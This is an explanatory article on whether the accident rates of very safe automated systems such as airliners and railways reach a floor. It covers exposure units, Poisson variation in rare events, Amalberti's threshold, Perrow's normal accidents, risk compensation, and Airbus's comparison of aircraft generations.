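# Safety ceilings: how safe automated and autonomous systems can become, and how far that can be predicted

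## How safety is measured and what a ceiling would be

A safety ceiling is a limit on how safe a system can become, that is, a lower limit on its accident rate. Accident rates appear to have flattened in some very safe industries, including commercial aviation, and safety researchers disagree about how much automation can lower them. Some hold that very safe systems stop improving, others that each generation of technology lowers the rate further, and others that nobody can establish that a system is very safe before it enters service.

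### Rates, exposure and units

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened, measured in, for example, flights, hours or kilometres. Dividing by exposure corrects for growth in traffic. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted 54 accidents in 2024 and 51 in 2025 (*2025 Full Year Accident Update*, 2026), while the number of flights rose from 37.9 million to 38.7 million. The rate therefore fell from 1.42 to 1.32 accidents per million flights, a slightly larger percentage drop than in the number of accidents.

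The choice of exposure measure can decide which of two systems looks safer. Suppose a traveller drives 10 km to an airport in twelve minutes and then flies 1,000 km in two hours. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives 78 deaths per billion passengers carried in 2025. An older article in The Conversation gives around five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres on British roads. We can use these two figures to compare the drive and the flight in three ways.

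| Deaths per billion | The drive | The flight |
|---|---|---|
| trips | 50 | 78 |
| hours | 250 | 39 |
| kilometres | 5 | 0.08 |

The flight is about 50% more dangerous than the drive per trip, but the drive is six times as dangerous per hour and more than sixty times as dangerous per kilometre. The inputs are rough because the British figure divides deaths by the distance vehicles travel, not the distance people travel, and a single crash caused 260 of the 387 airline deaths in 2025. Better data would not remove the spread between the rows, which comes entirely from the lengths and speeds of the two trips.

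The right unit depends on the question. If most of the danger in flying comes from take-off and landing, doubling a route's length roughly halves the death rate per kilometre without making any passenger safer, so deaths per flight is the better measure. Someone choosing between driving and flying the same 500 km needs to compare the risk of the whole journey, which on the figures above is 2,500 deaths per billion trips by road and 78 by air.

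The choice of numerator matters as much as the denominator. ICAO reports that between 2024 and 2025 accidents fell from 2.6 to 2.2 per million departures and fatal accidents fell from 0.27 to 0.11, but deaths per billion passengers rose from 65 to 78. Over the same two years, IATA counted a rise in fatal accidents from seven to eight, while ICAO counted a fall from ten to four. The two bodies count different things. ICAO's figures cover scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes above 5,700 kg, and IATA revised its own definition of an accident in 2023 and again in 2025. Figures from the two bodies do not belong on the same graph, and figures from different editions of the same report should be combined only with care.

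Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated time or number of uses. It is separate from safety, so an unreliable system can still be safe. *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) lists signals that show red because of a technical fault among the incidents that Norwegian railways log. Such a signal has failed, but the result is a stationary train. A system can also be reliable and unsafe. In the aviation accidents called controlled flight into terrain, a working aircraft flies into a mountain or the sea, often because the crew do not know the danger is there.

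Engineers write small risks as powers of ten. A risk of 10⁻⁶ is one in a million, 10⁻⁹ is one in a billion, and each step down the scale cuts the risk by 90%. IATA's rate for all accidents in 2025 is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per flight. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* gives IATA's fatal accident rate for 2021–2025 as one per 5.6 million flights, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. At 38.7 million flights a year, 10⁻⁶ means about 39 accidents a year, 10⁻⁷ about four, and 10⁻⁹ one every 26 years. The fatal accident rate was one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and has since fallen by more than a third, which is about a fifth of one step on this scale.

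A failure rate such as 10⁻⁹ is meaningless without a unit. The usual example of ultra-high reliability is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours. Testing before use cannot demonstrate reliability in this range. One machine would have to run continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

### Rare events and chance

When accidents happen independently of one another and the underlying risk stays constant, the yearly count still varies. It follows the Poisson distribution: if the long-run average is m accidents a year, the probability of exactly k accidents in a given year is

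P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

The standard deviation, which is the typical distance between one year's count and the average, is the square root of m, so as accidents become rarer, the count varies more relative to its average. In an industry that averages 100 accidents a year, the count typically varies by about ten, or a tenth of the average, while in one that averages four, it varies by about two, or half the average.

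If a railway has three accidents one year and six the next, the doubling is no evidence that anything has got worse. With a constant average of 4.5 accidents a year, exactly three occur in 17 per cent of years and exactly six in 13 per cent, so neither count is unusual. A difference this large between the two years is also common. If the risk and the traffic did not change, each of the nine accidents was equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss, and nine tosses split 6–3 or more unevenly about half the time.

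The same calculation shows that changes in official statistics can be weak evidence of a change in risk. ICAO calls the fall from ten fatal accidents to four a significant achievement, but if the risk had not changed, chance would split fourteen accidents at least that unevenly about 18 per cent of the time. The rise in all accidents a year earlier, from 66 in 2023 to 95 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025), is stronger evidence. After allowing for the extra flights, chance would produce a gap that wide about 6 per cent of the time. Even that is weak evidence, because people tend to remark on a pair of years when the gap is wide.

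Longer periods help, though less than one might hope. Elvik and Voll used annual statistics, operators' reports and newspaper archives to reconstruct every fatal collision, derailment or impact with a fixed object on Norwegian railways from 1962 to 2011. They found 23 accidents. By five-year period, the counts were 4, 5, 5, 2, 0, 2, 3, 1, 0 and 1. The decline is clear, but the risk had not vanished in 1982–86, when there were no accidents, because five followed in the next ten years. A single crash in 2000, which killed 19 people, dominates the death rate. Driving a car in Norway was five times as deadly per kilometre as riding a train if the chosen period includes that crash, and 35 times as deadly if it does not.

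To get round this, Elvik and Voll borrowed a method from earlier work on British trains and fitted a trend to the whole fifty years. The expected number of accidents in a period is

λ(t) = α · k(t) · e^(βt)

where k(t) is the distance that trains ran, α is a scaling constant and β is the rate of change in risk. The fitted curve gives 3.7 fatal train accidents per billion train-kilometres in 2011, or 0.17 a year, roughly one every six years. The expected number of deaths is shakier. It lies between 0.33 and 1.01 a year, depending on how one averages the deaths per accident.

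When β is negative, the fitted curve falls by the same percentage every year and approaches zero. This limits what the method can show about ceilings, because the curve has no term for a floor. A railway that was approaching a floor would still get a fitted line that fell below it.

### Four things "ceiling" can mean

People who speak of a safety ceiling may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. Two of them, a true floor and diminishing returns, fit a single formula:

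rate(t) = floor + a · t^(−b)

Here t is time or accumulated experience, a is the part of the starting rate that improvement can remove, and b sets how fast it goes. If the floor is above zero, the accident rate never falls below it, however long people work on the system. The safety researcher René Amalberti proposed a threshold of this kind for very safe systems. If the floor is zero, the rate keeps falling, but each further reduction takes more experience than the last. With b at 0.5, for instance, every halving of the rate requires four times as much total experience. Spending more on the same methods achieves nothing once the rate is at a true floor. Under diminishing returns, it still reduces the rate, though by a little less each year, so whether to continue depends on the price.

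Sparse data cannot separate the two. Imagine an airline industry with ten million flights a year and one fatal accident per million flights in its first year. In one version there is no floor, and the rate per million flights is t^(−0.5). In the other the floor is 0.15, and the rate is 0.15 + 0.85 · t^(−0.75). The expected numbers of fatal accidents are these:

| Year | No floor | Floor of 0.15 per million |
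|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

In year 25 the two versions differ by about a quarter of an accident, while chance alone moves that year's count by about 1.4 either way. The expected totals for the first 25 years are also too close to distinguish, at 86 and 85. The totals differ clearly only over the following 75 years, at about 100 and 144, and that comparison requires the industry to keep the same traffic and the same kind of technology for a century. A floor estimated from two or three decades of rare accidents therefore reflects the formula chosen to fit them.

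Another claim concerns the limits of measurement. The true accident rate may keep falling after accidents have become too rare for anyone to detect the decline. The problem is worse before a system enters service, because even a long run of tests without a failure supports only a modest claim about the failure rate. Strictly, this limits only what can be known about the rate. But Elvik and Voll ask whether it could also limit safety itself, because an organisation with too few accidents to learn from may lose the means to prevent the next one.

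The obvious substitute for counting accidents is to count lesser events, but those counts are hard to interpret. In Elvik and Voll's Norwegian figures, reported railway incidents rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. That could mean that hazards were increasing, that staff were noticing more of them, or that people were more willing to file reports. Elvik and Voll compared the incidents with the accidents of the same years and could not determine which explanation was correct.

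The remaining claim, about succession, is that safety stops improving from one generation of a technology to the next. The accident rate of one generation of aircraft or signalling may well level off as its makers remove the common faults and leave the rare ones. That does not establish a ceiling of this kind, because the next generation can start from a lower rate and follow its own curve. The ceiling exists only if the new generation is no safer than the last. Testing for it requires comparing generations at the same age and in the same kind of service, which an industry-wide average does not allow because it mixes old and new machines.

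### Automated and autonomous systems

An automated system carries out set functions while a human supervises or is ready to take over. An autonomous system performs the whole task and handles its own failures with no human standing by. The distinction matters for any forecast of safety because an autonomous system must also fill the safety role that the human has in an automated one.

For road vehicles, the standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The line between automated and autonomous falls between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to respond when it signals for help or when the vehicle visibly fails. At Level 4, the system handles the failure itself, for example by pulling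 onto the shoulder, switching on the hazard lights and calling for assistance. A Level 4 car may still get advice from a remote employee on how to get round a building site, but if it ever depends on that employee to take over the driving, it is Level 3.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous". It objects that the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside communication, and that in law autonomy means self-government, whereas these systems follow algorithms and their users' commands. It calls any system at Level 3 or above an "automated driving system" (ADS). Others use the abbreviation more loosely. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), for example, applies it to "fully autonomous driving systems". The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the system to do, so the level does not measure safety. SAE International also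 states that no set of tests can conclusively verify a level.

Every Level 3 or Level 4 system has an operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is allowed to work. SAE International calls this the "operational design domain" and gives as one example a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Such a vehicle might have a superb accident rate, but we could infer almost nothing from it about how the vehicle would fare on a wet motorway at night. A fair comparison with human drivers has to use human crashes on similar roads in similar conditions. Developers also usually widen the domain as a system improves, which makes it harder to tell whether safety has reached a ceiling. A fleet's accident rate can stay flat for years as it moves from quiet suburbs to motorways and snow, even while the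 system gets steadily better in each setting.

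## The view that very safe systems stop improving

The best-known argument for a safety ceiling comes from René Amalberti, a French physician who studies safety in aviation, medicine and industry. In his 2001 article, *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems*, he argued that safety measures work only over a certain range of risk. Rules, training and accident reports can make a dangerous activity fairly safe, but they become less effective as accidents become rarer. Near one disaster per 10 million operations (10⁻⁷), adding more of these measures no longer lowers the rate, though the industry still needs the existing ones to keep the rate from rising.

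### The ranking of activities

The argument begins with a comparison. Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005), in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, ranked industries, sports and branches of medicine by the risk of a fatal or catastrophic event per exposure. Their figures run roughly as follows, from the most dangerous to the safest:

| Risk per exposure | Activity |
|---|---|
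| More than 1 in 30 | Mountaineering, among climbers who have reached more than three Himalayan peaks of 8,000 metres |
| About 1 in 100 | Pioneering work with no limit on performance, such as repairing complex heart defects in children |
| About 1 in 10,000 | Surgery as a whole, charter airlines, small chemical companies |
| About 1 in 100,000 | Large chemical companies |
| About 1 in a million or less | Scheduled airlines, nuclear power, European railways, large food manufacturers, anaesthesia for healthy patients |

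*Patient safety, present and future* (Amalberti, 2016) extends the ranking and sorts the activities into three groups. In deep-sea fishing, wartime flying and emergency medicine, taking risks is the essence of the job, and safety depends on individual skill. Firefighters and merchant ship crews do not seek risk but cannot avoid it, so they rely on teams that adapt to what they find. Airlines, nuclear plants and blood banks exclude risk as far as they can, and their regulators keep front-line staff out of situations that the procedures do not cover. Excluding risk in this way limits how much work gets done. An airline cancels or diverts a flight when conditions fall outside its limits, even if the pilots could have coped, and a trawler captain who worked to the same standard would hardly ever fish.

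The numbers are rough, and the unit of exposure changes from row to row. One row counts anaesthetics, another flights, and the first seems to count climbers. Amalberti and colleagues claim only that the order is right, because the industries they chose differ in risk by many powers of ten. That reasonably supports placing mountaineering above airlines, but it gives little support for the order of neighbouring rows. Even for a single activity, the figure depends on what is counted. Amalberti's *Optimum System Safety and Optimum System Resilience* puts surgery at about one adverse event per thousand operations, ten times the 2005 figure, which covers only fatal events.

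### Why the remedies stop working

Amalberti's next premise is that people make an activity safer by giving something up. The climbers and surgeons at the top of the table are often the most skilled people in their fields, so lack of competence does not explain their accident rates. To become safer, they would have to stop attempting the hardest climbs and operations. Further down the table, professionals have given up their individuality. Airline passengers do not know or care who is flying the plane, and most patients feel the same about their anaesthetist, but patients choose their surgeon by name. Amalberti and colleagues see this standardisation as one reason anaesthesia for healthy patients is about a hundred times as safe as surgery.

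A concession of this kind works only once, so an airline whose pilots are already interchangeable cannot gain any more safety that way. The 2005 article lists five such barriers. A hospital that copies what airlines do now, without first making the concessions that airlines made decades ago, is working on the wrong barrier.

A very safe industry then has few accidents to learn from. Elvik and Voll, discussing Amalberti's 2001 article, write that those few have little in common, so investigating one teaches little about the next. The summary of the article in *Resilience engineering safety management systems*, a set of slides from the International Transport Forum, includes "Nothing to measure" and a warning that most unwanted events come as surprises.

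Organisations respond by adding rules. According to Amalberti and colleagues, European aviation regulators were issuing more than 200 new rules, policies and guidance documents a year in 2005, although the worldwide accident rate of commercial aviation had been about one in a million for years. Little was known about which existing rules kept flights safe, so the regulators never withdrew any. The rules became harder to apply, and pilots broke more of them.

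Rule-breaking can then become normal. *The Ideal and the Real*, a 2016 chapter that Amalberti wrote with Charles Vincent, describes how staff cut corners to save time and managers tolerate it because output rises. After a while hardly anyone notices, and the organisation is working so close to the edge of safety that one more lapse can hurt someone. The chapter's evidence comes from hospitals, where studies made before the big hygiene campaigns found that staff followed the hand-washing rules between 16 and 81 per cent of the time. Hospitals are far from the safe end of the table, so these figures show that drift is common, but not that it holds back the safest industries.

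Extra safety measures can also do direct harm. Over two decades, tighter rules on who may give blood cut the risk of catching HIV or hepatitis from a transfusion tenfold, but they also reduced the number of donors. In France, where the public had lost confidence in transfusion after a scandal over HIV, doctors used less blood. Amalberti and colleagues report that severe anaemia reappeared there as a result, so the rules had shifted some of the risk to patients who did not receive blood.

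Elvik and Voll describe two Norwegian railway accidents that show the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2010 an operator at a shunting yard in Oslo released the track brakes under a line of empty container wagons by mistake, and the wagons rolled down to the harbour. A rule required staff to set the parking brake on any train that stood for more than four hours, but nobody at the yard had heard of it. In 1993 a driver noticed smoke after about ten kilometres, found that he had left the parking brake on, and climbed down to release it. The locomotive rolled away without him and hit a local train, killing several people. A rule that relies on staff remembering to set the parking brake also relies on them remembering to release it.

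The last premise concerns human error. People learn to recover from mistakes by making some and seeing others, so a system that removes nearly all errors also removes the practice. Amalberti expresses the trade-off as a sum:

total safety = imposed safety + managed safety

Imposed safety comes from rules, technology and constraints. Managed safety comes from people noticing and dealing with the unexpected. In Amalberti's account, every large improvement in imposed safety reduces managed safety. Suppose a new rule adds three units of imposed safety and removes one unit of managed safety, for a net gain of two. If later rules also add three units but remove two and then three, the net gain falls to one and then to zero, and any further rule makes the system less safe. In his 2016 slides, Amalberti called raising imposed safety without losing managed safety "the next challenge". *Approaches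 to safety* (Amalberti, 2022) describes this challenge as "almost impossible".

### Where the threshold comes from

Amalberti took his threshold from observation rather than deriving it. The sum above explains how a ceiling could arise, but it has no units, and nobody has measured how much a given rule reduces managed safety, so the sum is as consistent with a ceiling of one accident in a thousand operations as with one in a billion.

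The figure of 10⁻⁶ comes from the ranking. Both sets of slides end the scale of risk there, with a line marked "No system beyond this point". But any ranking has a safest member, and a chart from an earlier decade would have ended at whatever rate the safest industry had then reached. The barriers have the same weakness. Amalberti and colleagues count a trait as a barrier if every activity at or below a given level of safety has it and no safer activity does. This is a reasonable way to find out how safe industries differ from dangerous ones at a given time, but it cannot show that the safest industry is unable to become safer, because there is no safer industry to compare it with.

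The threshold also changed, from 10⁻⁷ in 2001 to 10⁻⁶ in the later charts, which is ten times the risk. The difference may lie partly in what counts as an event, but it means that the ceiling has no fixed value to test. If we take the later charts literally and count fatal accidents per flight, airlines are already safer than the threshold, since IATA's recent rate is well below one per million.

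Elvik and Voll examined Amalberti's points on Norwegian railways, but they also could not determine whether safety had stopped improving. The rate of all railway accidents, including those at level crossings, fell by more than 80 per cent between 1962 and 2011. It was unusually low from 2006 to 2009 and rose in the next two years. The rise could be the start of a plateau or a return to the trend after a lucky spell.

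Amalberti's premises are therefore good reasons to expect diminishing returns from rules, reports and standardisation, but much weaker reasons to expect a true floor, because they don't cover what happens when an industry changes its methods or machines.

### Compliance and the counting of injuries

Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, note that many industries report few minor injuries and that this number has stopped falling, yet companies in these industries still occasionally have large, unexpected fatal accidents. After reviewing the safety literature, they conclude that the way organisations manage safety could be partly responsible for both the plateau and the accidents.

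They argue, roughly, that when a company ties bonuses, promotions and contracts to a low injury count, staff and contractors have a reason to keep quiet about injuries and near misses. Senior managers see a number close to zero and take it as proof that they have the risks under control, while the safety department spends its time on audits, paperwork and small infringements. In their view, neither the count nor this work is much help in judging the risk of an explosion, because explosions have different causes from minor injuries such as twisted ankles.

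Their main example is the Macondo disaster of 2010, when a blowout at a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people after six years of supposedly incident-free work. Two years earlier, BP had warned that it had "too many risk processes" to manage effectively. A study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 found that fewer reported incidents went with more deaths (a correlation of −0.82). Another study found that passengers ran a higher risk of dying on airlines that reported fewer incidents.

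These findings are a good reason to distrust a low injury count, but they are weaker evidence that counting injuries causes disasters. The correlations would look the same if badly run companies both hid their incidents and had more deaths, without either affecting the other. The case studies also have a selection problem, because we hear about the injury records of companies that later had a disaster, but seldom about companies with equally good records and no disaster. Dekker and Pitzer accept that the value of such practices depends on how safe the industry already is. They credit the checklists surgical teams use before operations with making patients safer, partly because the moments before an operation are calm and predictable.

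In *Safety III*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) accuses the safety theorist Erik Hollnagel of confusing two almost entirely different fields, the safety of products and systems and the safety of people at work. An engineer who designs flight controls does not judge them by counting injuries among mechanics. Leveson's objection also applies to the similar work of Dekker and Pitzer, although they recognise the distinction and part of their complaint is that companies ignore it. Most of the plateau they describe is in workplace injuries, so it cannot confirm a ceiling on the rate of air crashes.

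If Dekker and Pitzer are right, organisations can escape this plateau. They recommend that companies stay alert to bad news, bring in outsiders with fresh views, and give someone the authority to challenge accepted judgements about risk. Their argument is that one style of management can only make a system so safe, whereas Amalberti's applies to any system that grows safer by adding constraints.

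### Complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the limit lies in the technology itself. In his view, some systems will have accidents however well people run them, because they are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that each event quickly triggers the next, with little slack to interrupt the chain. Operators of a complex but loosely coupled system have time to work out what has gone wrong, and operators of a simple but tightly coupled one can recognise the problem and follow a prepared response. When a system has both properties, a few small failures can combine into a disaster before anyone understands what is happening.

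Adding safety devices may not help, because each device brings new parts and connections, and a backup can fail together with the equipment it protects. In Dekker and Pitzer's summary of Perrow's position, the only way to get to zero accidents is to dismantle the system. That claim implies a true floor above zero, but not a rate. An accident that is bound to happen eventually might happen once in ten years or once in ten thousand, and Perrow's two properties are not enough to determine which.

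The main reply came from researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which do complex and dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are the classic cases. The researchers attribute this record to habits that people can learn. Staff treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work and practise recovering from trouble. In an emergency, the person who knows most decides, whatever their rank. Amalberti and colleagues accept that such organisations have consistently had fewer of Perrow's "normal" accidents.

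Dekker and Pitzer are less impressed, pointing out that air traffic control, military operations, spaceflight and the Fukushima nuclear plant have all had accidents of Perrow's kind since 1984. The two positions are partly compatible, since good habits can make an accident much rarer without making it impossible. The high-reliability record also provides little evidence about the very safest industries. Amalberti and colleagues put high-reliability organisations at better than one catastrophe in 10,000 exposures and reserve the range of one in 100,000 to one in a million for systems that run on strict procedures. In their view, an organisation that relies on adaptable experts is doing dangerous work well but will not be as safe as an airline.

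Engineers object to this research for a different reason. *Safety III* (2026), a later paper by Leveson, describes high-reliability theory as part of an approach opposite to systems engineering, which tries to design safety into a system from the start. If a designer can remove a dangerous interaction, the operators do not have to be good at catching it. Tight coupling and complexity would then be at least partly design choices, and a floor that depends on them would change with the design.

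Critics also charge that Perrow's theory cannot be refuted. He offered no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, so two analysts can place the same plant in different categories. If a plant that looks complex and tightly coupled runs for forty years without a disaster, a defender can say that the disaster has not happened yet, or that the plant was less tightly coupled than it seemed. This criticism is fair to the theory as a forecast but weakens it less as advice to designers, who can compare two versions of a system and choose the one with fewer hidden interactions and more slack.

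### Risk compensation

People may also offset a safety gain by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the safety equipment required in American cars had not reduced total road deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks and the extra danger fell partly on pedestrians. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further, proposing that each person has a target level of risk and drives faster or slower until the perceived risk matches it. On this theory, a safer car or road brings no lasting benefit unless it also changes the level of risk people are willing to accept.

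The best-known field test took place in Munich, where a taxi company ran some cabs with anti-lock brakes and others without. The cabs were otherwise alike and worked in the same city traffic. Over several years, both groups had about the same number of accidents. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers, without knowing which brakes each cab had, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. Drivers apparently responded to the better brakes by driving faster.

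Evidence on other devices is mixed. Studies of seat belts have generally found that they save lives, with little or no offsetting change in driving. One plausible reason anti-lock brakes differ is that drivers can feel them working whenever they stop hard, and can use the improvement, whereas they don't notice a collapsible steering column until a crash. Taxi drivers also have more to gain from speed than most people.

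Professionals in very safe systems adapt as well. Most Norwegian railway lines have a system that automatically brakes a train if it approaches a red signal too fast. Elvik and Voll cite an interview in which a driver admitted to using it "now and then for automatic stopping". Drivers have had little reason to worry, since none of the thousands of times a train had passed a red signal since 2000 had led to a collision. Between 2006 and 2011 this happened nearly 700 times a year, often because the signal was faulty or had changed too late.

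Railway managers made a similar trade. On a passenger train, the conductor double-checks the signal before departure. Freight trains also had a second check until the railway dropped it many years ago, leaving the driver to depart without one. Elvik and Voll see this partly as a way to cut costs and partly as an adaptation to the other barriers, which would probably catch a mistake.

The Norwegian accident rate fell by more than 80 per cent in fifty years. It would have stayed roughly the same if drivers and managers had fully compensated, so they evidently offset only part of the gain in safety. It is impossible to tell from these figures how large that part was, because automatic braking was only one of many changes over the period.

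## The view that each generation of technology lowers the accident rate

Many engineers accept Amalberti's point that adding rules, training and reports achieves less and less, but they hope for more from new technology, which they think can remove causes of accidents that no rule could. Jet airliners provide the best evidence, because the industry has changed its technology three times since the 1950s and has counted flights and accidents for most of that time.

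### Four generations of airliner

*A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Airbus, 2026) sorts jets into four generations by technology and gives a ten-year average fatal accident rate for each.

| Generation | In service from | New technology | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots, dials and gauges | Comet, Boeing 707 | 2.45 | about 1981 |
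| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | Boeing 727, DC-9 | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers | Boeing 757, MD-80 | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 | 0.04 | 2025 |

The rate falls with each generation, by factors of about 2, 8 and 3.5. The latest figure, 0.04 per million flights (4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight), is below both of Amalberti's thresholds, the original 10⁻⁷ and the later 10⁻⁶. He was writing about whole industries rather than one class of aircraft, but it is hard to see what would keep the industry's rate at 10⁻⁷ if every airline flew generation 4 aircraft and matched this figure.

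The rates for particular kinds of accident support this view better than the totals do, because the largest falls came in the accidents each technology was designed to prevent. One of these is controlled flight into terrain. The first ground-warning devices measured only the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so they gave little notice of a steep slope ahead. Their successor, the terrain awareness and warning system, compares the aircraft's position, altitude and direction with a digital map of the ground, predicts the path ahead, and warns the crew to climb if there is a hill in the way. Generation 3 aircraft also have moving maps and navigation computers, which make crews less likely to lose track of their position. Airbus puts the rate of fatal flights into terrain 87 per cent lower for generation 3 than for generation 2, and counts none for generation 4 in the past ten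 years.

Airlines can fit the warning system to aircraft they already own, so its benefit does not depend entirely on buying new ones. Over 20 years, the share of flights on aircraft with both this system and a navigation computer rose from 68 to 99 per cent, and the industry's rate of fatal flights into terrain fell by 94 per cent. That is close to the fall we would expect if nearly all of these accidents happened to aircraft without the equipment, because those aircraft's share of flights fell by 97 per cent, from 32 to 1 per cent.

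Fly-by-wire controls address another kind of accident, loss of control in flight. The pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. Designers can program limits into these computers, a feature known as flight envelope protection. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, if it meets the air at too steep an angle. In an A320 whose systems are working normally, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets only the steepest angle that is still safe. Similar limits apply to bank, speed and the load on the structure. The protection depends on sensors, and if the computers lose reliable data, the crew may have to fly without it.

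Airbus puts the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91 per cent lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3. Over the past ten years, generation 4 had no such accidents in roughly 150 million flights, while generation 3 had 0.06 per million flights. At generation 3's rate, generation 4 would have been expected to have about nine, and the probability of having none would have been about one in 8,000. However, this category excludes accidents caused mainly by component failure, so a crash that began with a fault in the fly-by-wire system itself could be counted in a different category. The total accident rate is therefore needed to judge whether the new controls did more good than harm.

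If the aircraft account for the lower total, airlines can improve the industry's safety record by retiring old ones. Generation 4 aircraft made 59 per cent of the 35.2 million flights in 2025, and generation 3 aircraft made nearly all the others. At Airbus's accident rates, that mix produces an average of 2.9 fatal accidents a year, while a fleet of only generation 4 aircraft would average 1.4. But airlines can make this gain only once, because there is no fifth generation. Generation 4 dates from 1988, and Airbus still places its newest designs in it, including the A350 and the A220.

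### How much of the difference comes from the aircraft

Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison. It defined the generations, and its aircraft made 79 per cent of generation 4 flights in 2025. Because it sorts aircraft by technology and not by age, the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is in generation 3, while the A320, which entered service in 1988, is in generation 4.

The rates for generations 1 and 2 also come from earlier periods, roughly 1972 to 1981 and 1999 to 2008 respectively. Since 1981, airlines have also adopted crew resource management, which trains pilots to share information and question each other's decisions, and formal systems for managing safety. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. A Boeing 707 flown by a modern crew between modern airports would presumably have a rate below 2.45, but nobody knows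 how far below.

The rates for generations 3 and 4 cover the same ten years, which makes them easier to compare, but the aircraft are not used in the same way. FlightGlobal reported that an earlier edition of Boeing's annual accident summary highlighted high accident rates in Africa. If airlines with weaker safety records tend to buy older aircraft, generation 3's rate will include the effects of poorer maintenance, training and airports. Cargo airlines also keep aircraft for a long time, and Airbus counts their flights in its rates.

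The accidents of 2025 show how this can distort the comparison. Airbus counts three fatal accidents that year, all involving generation 3 aircraft. In one, a regional jet collided with a US Army helicopter near Washington. The other two involved cargo aircraft that Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists as 32 and 34 years old. The first, a 747, veered off a runway in Hong Kong and hit a ground vehicle. The second, an MD-11, lost an engine during take-off in Louisville. All three accidents widen the gap between the generations, but envelope protection would probably not have prevented any of them.

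Boeing also gives figures by aircraft type, which allow a closer comparison. The table below counts fatal hull losses, which are accidents that killed someone and left the aircraft destroyed or too damaged to be worth repairing.

| Aircraft | In service from | Airbus's generation | Hull losses with deaths | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-300 to -500 | 1984 | 3 | 21 | 0.27 |
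| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | 1998 | 3 | 11 | 0.08 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2017 | 3 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Airbus A320 family | 1988 | 4 | 14 | 0.07 |
| Airbus A320neo family | 2016 | 4 | 1 | 0.04 |

The A320 family and the 737s introduced in 1998 are direct competitors of similar size. Only the A320 has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection, yet their accident rates are almost the same. These are lifetime rates, and the A320's includes ten earlier years when flying was more dangerous, so it may be somewhat safer than the table suggests. The accident counts, 14 and 11, are also small enough that the true rates could differ by about a factor of two, but they are hard to reconcile with the factor of three and a half between generations 3 and 4 in Airbus's figures.

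The 737 models introduced in 1998 also have less than a third of the accident rate of those introduced in 1984, although Airbus puts both in generation 3. Fly-by-wire doesn't explain that difference, which must come from better equipment, better airlines or safer flying in general. Much of the gap between generations 3 and 4 therefore probably reflects the older types and more demanding use in generation 3. The near-disappearance of the accidents that envelope protection targets is stronger evidence for it than the total accident rate.

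### The accidents behind 0.04

The rate of 0.04 accidents per million flights rests on only about six accidents, by our estimate from Airbus's flight totals. Multiplying each year's flights by generation 4's share gives about 1 million flights in 1995, 5 million in 2005 and 15 million in 2015. Joining these points with straight lines gives about 140 million flights by the end of 2015. Airbus puts the total by the end of 2025 at 293 million, which leaves roughly 150 million for the past ten years. Multiplying that by the rate gives six.

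Under a Poisson distribution, a count of six accidents is reasonably consistent with long-run averages from 2.2 to 13.1 (the usual 95 per cent interval), or about 0.015 to 0.087 accidents per million flights. The true rate could be less than half the published one or more than twice as high. Even the upper end is slightly below Amalberti's original 10⁻⁷.

Airbus also gives a rate of 0.02 per million flights, which excludes accidents that killed only people on the ground. In one such accident, in Lima in 2022, an A320neo struck a fire engine during take-off, killing firefighters but nobody on board. On the same estimate, this rate corresponds to about three accidents in ten years, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.058.

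A single additional accident would change these rates noticeably. Airbus's figures omit the Air India Boeing 787, a generation 4 aircraft, that crashed shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people. Airbus excludes accidents whose cause investigators have not yet classified, and Boeing's summary omits the crash for the same reason. Including it would raise the estimated count from six to seven and the rate from 0.04 to about 0.05, or from 0.02 to about 0.03 without ground-only accidents.

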